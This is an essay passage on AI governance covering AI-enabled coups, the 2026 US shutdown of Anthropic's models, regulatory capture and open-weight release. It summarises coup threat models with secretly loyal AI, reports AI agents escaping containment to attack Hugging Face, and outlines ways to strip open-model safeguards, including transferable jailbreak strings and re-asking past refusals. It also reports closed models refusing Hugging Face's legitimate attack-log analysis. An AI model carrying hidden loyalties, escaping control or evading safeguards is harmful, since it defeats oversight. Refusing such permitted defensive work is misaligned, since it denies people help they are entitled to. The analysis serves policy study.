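Howard's argument therefore depends on very effective defenders. He expects defenders to be this effective, partly because experts in biology and computer security would have the full model too. If defenders could stop only half of the attempts, spreading the model would be far more dangerous than leaving it with the five companies. The calculation leaves out one advantage of wide access: people with powerful models of their own might also stop a company from seizing power.

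Howard supports his trust in the public with history. For most of the past, he writes, societies kept education and power for an elite because they thought this was safer. Enlightenment thinkers asked what would happen if everyone had schooling and a vote. Their opponents, such as the French philosopher Joseph de Maistre, replied that people were too wicked to be free, and Howard thinks the success of liberal democracy has proved them wrong. He also cites "elite panic", sociologists' term for elites' tendency to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and need controlling. The writer Rebecca Solnit's main counterexample is the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, after which public anger at the one-party state helped revive civil society.

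These examples show that most people behave well, but Howard needs to show more than that. Other voters can outvote a malicious voter, but a malicious person with an easily made weapon can act without anyone's agreement, which is the problem at the centre of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to rulers, so distrust of the public is a poor reason to trust whoever ends up in charge. A single bad president or chief executive could misuse a monopoly, and the people who compete hardest for such positions are not a random sample of humanity.

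### Coups carried out with AI

Even a dictator relies on other people, because soldiers have to use force for him and civil servants have to carry out his orders. They can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine what would happen if AI made them unnecessary. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they describe three dangers:

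- **Open loyalty to one leader.** The head of a government or an AI company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody could build a hidden allegiance into systems that other people later rely on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few senior officials could keep the strongest abilities to themselves and use them to gather power until they were ready to act.

Forethought, the research organisation that published the work, considers company leaders, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and thinks they could succeed even in an established democracy. What Howard fears could therefore happen without theft or gradual economic dominance. But this supports his remedy only in some cases. An inspector with access to a laboratory might discover a plot by its chief executive, but the same access could help a president who was planning one.

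Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that divide power instead of leaving it unregulated. They recommend that AI developers write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier models with several outside groups. They also recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is the easiest measure to support, because it would also protect a government against an ordinary fault in one company's product. Audits are harder to rely on, because secret loyalties are difficult to detect. Sharing models more widely also creates more places from which they could be stolen.

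A company's right to refuse government demands is another check on state power, and in 2026 the US government tried to weaken it. The Pentagon first imposed sanctions on Anthropic, which the digital rights group EFF says were retaliation for the company's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons or spy on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. Chatham House reports that a national security directive on June 5 ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company can still refuse and lose the business, but the directive favours suppliers that are least likely to object to an unlawful order.

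### One Western project or several?

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The following month, Forethought considered the general idea of centralising AGI development in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

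Merging Western companies' AI projects into one would end the race among them, but it might intensify the race with China, whose leaders could see a merged, state-backed project as a greater threat. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a government could protect one project better than several, but foreign spies would try harder to break into it. Concentration of power is a clearer risk, because a single project would have no rivals to watch it, compete for its customers or offer the government an alternative supplier. Mainly for that reason, Forethought leaned tentatively against a merger, though it thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement emerges.

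This comparison separates central *regulation* from central *development*, which Howard tends to treat as the same thing. A regulator could supervise five competing companies without owning a model. It would have less power than the head of a single national project, who would both control the technology and judge whether it was safe. Someone who accepts the evidence on coups therefore has a strong reason to oppose a national monopoly, but a much weaker reason to oppose a safety regulator.

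### Thiel's world state and Barak's checks and balances

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, takes this worry furthest. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he argued that people who fear existential risks tend to arrive at world government as the solution. He cited *One World or None*, a 1940s short film about the atomic bomb, as one example. He also invoked the Antichrist of Christian tradition, who in his account would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He thinks anyone who discusses existential risks should count a totalitarian world state among them.

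That addition is reasonable, and Bostrom's own discussion of global governance includes the same warning. But Thiel treats a possible outcome as the likely one. Most of the American proposals of 2026 stop at national rules or agreements between governments. Douthat raised the more personal objection that Palantir's surveillance technology would be useful to just such a tyrant. Thiel answered that this was not what he thought he was doing.

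In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, raises a more moderate version of the same worry from inside the industry. He wrote the essay after a discussion with Altman and took its title from a 1967 poem that inspired Californian hackers who wanted to replace giant computers with small, cheap machines that anyone could own. They largely succeeded, but AI is moving in the opposite direction because developers make models more capable by using more computing power, data and electricity. Barak fears that the few parties able to afford such systems could capture all the economic value, and that people may hand ever more control to the AI itself.

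Unlike Howard, he therefore starts from cost instead of regulation. He concludes that no single party, including a well-meaning AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He argues that a model's good character can't replace a democratic process, just as the United States hasn't relied on its presidents being saints. He is also wary of giving up freedom in emergencies. There were real Soviet spies during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency did pursue real terrorists, but he thinks Americans later realised that the loss of freedom hadn't been worth it.

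His examples are good evidence that governments overreact to real threats. They are less helpful for judging an irreversible danger, because the public had to live through the McCarthy era to learn that it had gone too far. Barak asks for investment in safeguards and for evidence about how well they work, but he doesn't say who should have the power to stop a dangerous model or how others would restrain whoever held it. Davidson and colleagues list audits, shared access and multiple suppliers, which are one way to fill that gap.

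### Eighteen days in June 2026

Events in June 2026 tested these fears. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit powerful models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

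*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Outsiders had no good way to judge between these accounts because the Commerce Department did not publish its evidence.

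The legal basis was uncertain too. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the provisions Commerce had cited. One concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied to every foreign national. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither establishes that letting someone use a chatbot counts as exporting it. Users receive answers but not the model's weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempt compiled software, even though engineers can partly reverse-engineer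 it.

The restriction ended through negotiation. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but kept the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Fortune (2026) reported that he said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but "alignment" in this sense is not a standard that another company could follow or a court could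 apply.

For a few days, a member of the cabinet decided which organisations could use one of the most capable models in the world, and all of them were American. The European Union had secured access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, but lost it days later. This is close to Howard's division between people with full access and people without it, except that export law produced it rather than a licensing board. The public lost access to a product, but Anthropic kept the models throughout and its technical lead was unchanged. As Chatham House points out, blocking a model just before release does nothing to slow development.

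### "Presidential regulation"

The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman described this style of government before the Anthropic case. In *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025), they argue that presidents increasingly bypass both Congress and their own agencies to impose sweeping economic rules. Courts review such rules less closely than agency rules, especially when a president cites foreign affairs or national security, and the president doesn't have to consult the public first. Meyer and Sitaraman call the result less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary regulation. Presidents of both parties have governed this way, and the paper's examples include President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to regulate AI developers.

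A Jotwell review of the article explains why this is undemocratic even though voters elect the president. Legislation requires compromise among representatives from the whole country, and agencies have to hear from the people their rules affect. By contrast, a president acting alone chooses which experts and interest groups to listen to.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the term to the June order. It doesn't fit exactly, because Meyer and Sitaraman use it for presidents acting under their own powers, and here an agency sent a letter under a statute. But the order had most of the features they criticise. Commerce can impose this kind of control on one company immediately, without public comment, and Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary judicial review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic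 “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

### Is the problem central authority or the missing law?

The June order relied on a statute that Congress had written for other purposes, and that statute contained no test for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous to use. Much, but not all, of what went wrong follows from this.

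| What happened in June | Could a law written for AI prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Commerce published no evidence | Yes, by requiring officials to publish findings, with secrets removed |
| The ban took effect on the day the letter arrived | Mostly, though officials would need an exception for emergencies and might overuse it |
| Anthropic said that rival models had the same abilities | Partly, by requiring one test for all, but officials could still choose whom to investigate first |
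| The government chose who got Mythos 5 back | Partly, by setting criteria for access and allowing appeals |
| One decision cut off users all over the world | No, since any power to block a widely used model can do this |

The case is therefore mainly an argument against unrestricted discretion. On the day Anthropic lost both models, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. By late June, even executives who had supported Trump's promise of deregulation were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

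Opponents of central authority have two good replies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects an AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration to punish companies that are out of political favour, whatever its founding law requires. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic makes that fear plausible. The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only on goods that pass through a physical checkpoint, and software doesn't. The June controls worked in the narrow sense that both models went offline by midnight, because Anthropic controlled the servers they ran on. The controls would have achieved nothing if the models' weights had already been public.

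The first reply is a stronger reason to divide the authority than to have no law. For example, outside experts could judge the model, an agency could decide on the restriction and a court could review it quickly. The White House had ruled out licensing ten days before the order, and the lack of a licensing law did not stop Commerce from switching the models off. Meyer and Sitaraman's account suggests that this will recur, because gridlock in Congress leaves regulation to the executive, and courts that strike down ambitious agency rules make direct presidential action more attractive. Defeating every bill for an AI regulator may therefore leave the president to regulate by letter.

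A new law would not be enough if officials could still use export controls instead. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, expects the administration to use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate". To prevent that, Congress would have to make its new procedure the only lawful way to block a model and let the company challenge any other attempt in court.

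## Do rules justified by fear protect the companies that ask for them?

A law setting out how officials may block an AI model would greatly affect AI companies, so they have a strong reason to help write it. Critics of central control suspect that such a law would protect the companies that had warned of catastrophe. Economists had explained this kind of regulatory capture long before anyone proposed regulating AI.

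### How an industry captures its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries acquire from politicians in return for votes and money. A government can subsidise an industry, fix its prices, hinder substitutes for its products and keep out new competitors. A rule that adds a few dollars to the price of a flight may be worth millions to an airline, but it costs each passenger too little to be worth fighting, so only the airlines organise.

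Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules can also have sincere supporters. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on religious grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, so the bootleggers never had to argue for it in public. In the essay discussed earlier, Andreessen applies this model to AI, with people who fear extinction as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from a closed market as the bootleggers. He expects the bootleggers to win. The model is less helpful for judging individuals, since an executive could both fear extinction and profit from a closed market.

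Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, points out that lawmakers who know they don't understand a technology turn to people who do, and that the dominant companies supplying this expertise have their own interests. It warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public are especially vulnerable to this influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that groups outside the AI industry might be the ones to capture an AI regulator. Doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies also have income to protect, and they might push a central authority to hold AI back.

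### The airline regulator that admitted nobody

Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for four decades. Congress set up the system in 1938 with the support of the airlines' trade association. A company that wanted to fly between states had to prove that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it didn't. Between 1950 and 1974 the board approved none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled airline business, according to *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982) by Stephen Breyer, who had worked on a Senate investigation of the board.

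The board also controlled fares, but not those of airlines that flew within a single state. Passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco paid roughly half the fares the board set for eastern routes of similar length. Congress removed most of the controls in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency that certified airlines as safe. Dozens of new airlines then met its standards and started flying. The board had done the damage through its power to decide whether the country needed another airline, which safety never required. An AI law would repeat the mistake if it let officials decide whether the market needs another frontier developer, or gave existing developers a say in that decision.

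### "Go ahead"

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, accused both Amodei and Altman of seeking regulatory capture. In a post that Townhall (2026) quoted at length, he told them to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission.

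Sacks thought the AI companies asking for regulation really wanted a suspension of antitrust law that would let them form a cartel, an approval process that would replace product liability, and evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. He also said that slowing down was good business, since a cyberattack using their models could expose them to enormous lawsuits and customers prefer predictable products. If they insisted on regulation before slowing down, he would treat their campaign as a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

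The companies' best answer is that a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival, possibly a less careful one. A duopoly would weaken this answer, because two companies can reach an agreement and watch each other more easily than ten can. But even two companies can face a prisoner's dilemma, and Anthropic would still have to worry about OpenAI. Sacks's solution was for them to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but such a deal between rivals could need the antitrust protection he mocked. The legal risk may be manageable, judging by the title of an article for lawyers by Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

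The duopoly claim also looked weaker within weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. This makes a two-company frontier hard to believe in, though a company's claim about one index doesn't prove that it leads overall. The same article quotes Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the nearest rival is three months behind, Anthropic's six-week training delay could use up half its lead.

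Sacks was right that the companies could do something immediately. Anthropic delayed its training and also put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. By Sacks's test, this should have earned it some goodwill. But these steps don't show that Anthropic could sustain a year-long slowdown without an agreement or a law.

His charge combines three claims that need different evidence: that the rules would benefit the companies asking for them, that this benefit is why the companies ask, and that the rules are therefore bad.

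### Would the companies benefit?

Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever a company's size, so the burden is heaviest for small companies. If every AI developer had to pay for a $5 million safety audit each year (an invented figure), the audit would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's.

| Developer's annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue |
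|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% |

The smallest company loses a share of its revenue a thousand times as large as the share the largest company loses. It might have to raise its prices or close, and the largest could then take its customers. Something similar happened when the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

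Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his view that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them".

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules in Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would cover a developer only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The smallest company in the table would then pay nothing and gain a slight advantage over the others. The financial test would also help keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper, whereas a compute threshold alone could cover more and more of them.

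The rules would still apply to a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, but it could probably afford the audit. A $5 million audit would equal 0.5% of a $1 billion annual research budget. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an economist who said that the worry about regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

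Delay could be a more serious barrier than fees. An established company can live on its existing products while it waits for a decision, but a newcomer may run out of money. A licence with no deadline therefore protects incumbents much more than an audit does. But Amodei's proposed waiting period might have the opposite effect. Anthropic's 14-day version applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote the 60-to-90-day version the same way, the leader would have to wait before using its new model to build the next one, while a company further behind could carry on. A leader that wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose such a rule.

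The largest companies would still gain from some of what they ask for. A single national rule would save them the expense of following many state laws, and antitrust relief would let them coordinate. The evidence that they would gain by driving out small developers is much weaker, as long as the exemptions stay in place.

### Is profit the reason they ask?

Sacks's accusation about liability conflicts with what Anthropic has since said publicly. Amodei wrote in a November essay, quoted by thezvi, that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". But he wants liability to depend on fault, and a company that has passed an official audit will find it easier to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. Regulation could therefore reduce a company's exposure even if the law contained no provision on liability.

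The accusation about antitrust has more support. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) lists antitrust protection for information sharing among the subjects OpenAI lobbied on between July and September. Such protection could help competitors warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but if Congress drafted it loosely, it could also help them coordinate prices or release dates.

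Anthropic has taken positions that would subject it to more regulation. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the bill required large developers to publish security policies and report serious incidents within 15 days. That June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. A company interested only in avoiding regulation would have welcomed the moratorium.

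Supporting a rule can cost a company little if it already does what the rule requires. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require its existing practices, so that it avoids further spending while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic published its own safety policy in 2023, two years before it endorsed SB 53.

Anthropic's commercial incentives are now stronger. Before listing on the Nasdaq in November 2026, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a report in a Greek business newspaper. The shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. One day's trading in a volatile new stock proves little, and the rise fits both Sacks's view that restraint can be good business and the view that Anthropic is sincere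 and investors don't mind.

People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture may also have something to gain. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that make the accusation when it suits their interests, citing Andreessen's venture capital firm as one example. An investor in AI start-ups could lose money if Congress regulates them. If having a financial interest discredited an argument, many arguments against regulation would be discredited too.

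### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. The draft is better evidence than Anthropic's speeches and essays because the company did not write it for the public.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check each developer and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

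People who want strong AI regulation were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the main criticisms in a statement that thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

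| What the draft said | The critics' objection | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them | Evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit | It is preparing requirements for evaluators and considering how to stop developers from shopping around |
| The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators | The court had to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but the draft didn't mention the harm of leaving it in use | The power needs protection against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody uses it |
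| The threshold was $1 billion or 50 people | Many serious incidents would fall below it | The figures came from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
| Federal law would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | States would lose stronger protections, and state courts might lose the power to halt a dangerous model | The wording was "not precise enough", and states should keep an important role |

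Some of the criticism went too far, including thezvi's claim that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything under the draft's thresholds. Cimino says the draft would require a developer to report any model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack, though a court would have had difficulty blocking the model. The draft would also let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally. Hashim praises its provisions on security and automated AI research.

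The draft doesn't fit the kind of capture Sacks described. A company using regulation to hold back its rivals would want strict rules and a powerful agency, but this bill would have made the agency weak and exempted small developers. Critics thought Anthropic was using the bill to protect itself from the government. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He added that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit the emergency powers, for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had good reason to fear this after the events of June.

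Fear of a hostile president can explain why the draft sent every decision to block a model through a court. It can't explain why evaluators could certify themselves, since officials can license evaluators without gaining power to switch off a model, or why the draft limited state courts, which don't answer to the president. Those two provisions look more like the result of an industry's usual preference for light supervision.

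In June Anthropic had said that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored his state's frontier AI law, found the draft weaker than that framework. By late November Amodei was asking for a federal law that would mostly serve as a minimum. Public criticism may have caused the change. If so, public scrutiny is one practical defence against capture, although only some of the company's requests become public.

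### Capture can also keep rules weak

Stigler's airlines wanted a regulator to protect them from competition, but other industries do better with a weak regulator or none. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies' use of AI policy to affect competition.

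The experts also said how companies exert influence:

| Route of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by shaping which problems lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and influencing academic research | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and experts | 7 |
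| Influence through the media | 7 |

Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Wei and colleagues also warn that companies often support regulation less in private than in public, and Anthropic's draft is a fairly good example.

These counts record what experts considered important, and 17 interviews can't measure how often each method works. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. One of the three who discussed competition said AI developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies, so the study may understate how much the largest companies would now gain by keeping competitors out.

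Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of corporate influence in news coverage of major international AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of influence and compared the industry's methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a biased sample because reporters write about conflict and can't cover meetings they don't know about. Still, both studies suggest that people who worry about regulatory capture should worry at least as much about missing rules as about excessive ones.

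Lobbying records show how much companies spend, but not what they want. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog group POGO puts the three companies' total at $7.5 million rather than $5.79 million because they use different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

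Infobae also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation. The lobbying filings can't support a claim that strong. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that they don't show whether a company supported or opposed each part of a bill, or whether its lobbying succeeded. Anthropic's spending includes work on export controls, which Amodei wants Congress to tighten, and on its own draft bill, which would impose some binding duties and remove others. Meta's total covers social media as well as AI.

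### Does a selfish motive make a rule bad?

A company can profit from a good law. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol then limited CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering as a result. DuPont's profits were a poor reason to reject the limits, because scientists could check the damage without trusting DuPont.

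Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public, so successful lobbying for a useful rule doesn't count. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that large AI companies would benefit from some of the rules they propose, and it suggests that their motives are mixed. It doesn't support the conclusion that the rules are therefore bad, and Sacks offers no separate argument that an audit or a waiting period would not make anyone safer.

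People who want regulation can also fear capture. The subheading of *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but urges readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who holds this view can accept the companies' warnings and still reject parts of their bills. Self-certified evaluators would be a bad idea whoever proposed them, and a size threshold that spares start-ups would be a good idea even if the company proposing it stood to gain.

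A company's motives matter more when lawmakers have to rely on what it tells them. Scientists outside DuPont could measure the ozone layer, but often only a developer can examine its unreleased model, and the developer may have reasons to exaggerate or hide the danger. Independent evaluators are therefore essential, and Sacks's complaint that METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff deserves an answer even from people who reject the rest of his post. Developers could still pay for the evaluations, as they would under Anthropic's draft, but a public body could license the evaluators and assign one to each developer, which would give evaluators less reason to please the companies they judge.

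## Do openly released models make the world safer or more dangerous?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, which supporters of open release count among its main safety advantages. But criminals can also download the model and remove its developer's safeguards. Whether open release makes people safer depends on who gains more from it, and this may differ between hacking and biology.

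### What the "Open Weights" letter argues

The July 2026 letter, which Microsoft published with its list of signatories, makes three economic arguments. Open weights widen access, since a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying frontier-model prices for routine work. They increase competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications. They also give customers more control. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own computers, keep its data there and avoid depending on a single supplier.

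Few people dispute these benefits. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei accepts all three in a statement for the company. He thinks, however, that open weights help competition only in some uses.

The letter's arguments about safety are more controversial. The signatories argue that defenders should have models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers will find and fix weaknesses in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of released weights, but they oppose a prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That approach is risky because nobody can undo a release once the harm has been demonstrated.

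Two events in the summer of 2026 support the worry about single points of failure. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its customers lost both models within hours, whereas an open model on their own computers would have kept working. In July, Hugging Face tried to use commercial closed models to analyse the logs of the attack by OpenAI's agents, but Axios reported that the models refused on security grounds. The company used open models instead. Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, but a victim may not have been approved by the time it needs help.

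Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can use an open model during an attack, which most hospitals lack.

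### Who signed, and what they sell

| Company | What it mainly sells | Did it sign? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Chips for training and running models | Yes, at the start |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Yes, at the start |
| Hugging Face | Services for hosting and using open models | Yes, at the start |
| Meta | Advertising | Yes, at the start |
| Amazon | Retail goods and cloud computing | Yes, later |
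| Google | Advertising and cloud computing; its AI models are mostly closed | Yes, later |
| OpenAI | Access to mostly closed models | Yes, later |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | No |

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) calls Anthropic the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter. Critics accused it of protecting its closed models from cheaper rivals, which Amodei denied, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, but they gave up little by signing because the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing a model. None of the Chinese developers of leading open models, such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, is listed as a signatory.

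### Release without an undo button

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the best-known case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accept that open release had brought large net benefits until then, but argue that some highly capable models, likely to appear soon, would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

They describe three ways in which published weights help an attacker:

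- **Removing filters.** A user who runs the model can delete the code that blocks dangerous requests. In the image generator Stable Diffusion, this took the removal of one line.
- **Retraining.** A user can train the model further on chosen examples, a process called fine-tuning, to restore abilities the developer had suppressed or to add new ones.
- **Studying the weights.** Researchers used open models to generate strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

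The last of these means that one company's release can weaken another's safeguards. Retraining a model takes more skill than deleting a filter, but costs far less than building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour.

Safeguards on open models were still weak in 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that they barely hindered its hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Closed models have stronger safeguards, though these can also be jailbroken. When that happens, the developer can repair the safeguard, ban the user or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses those options when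 it publishes a model's weights.

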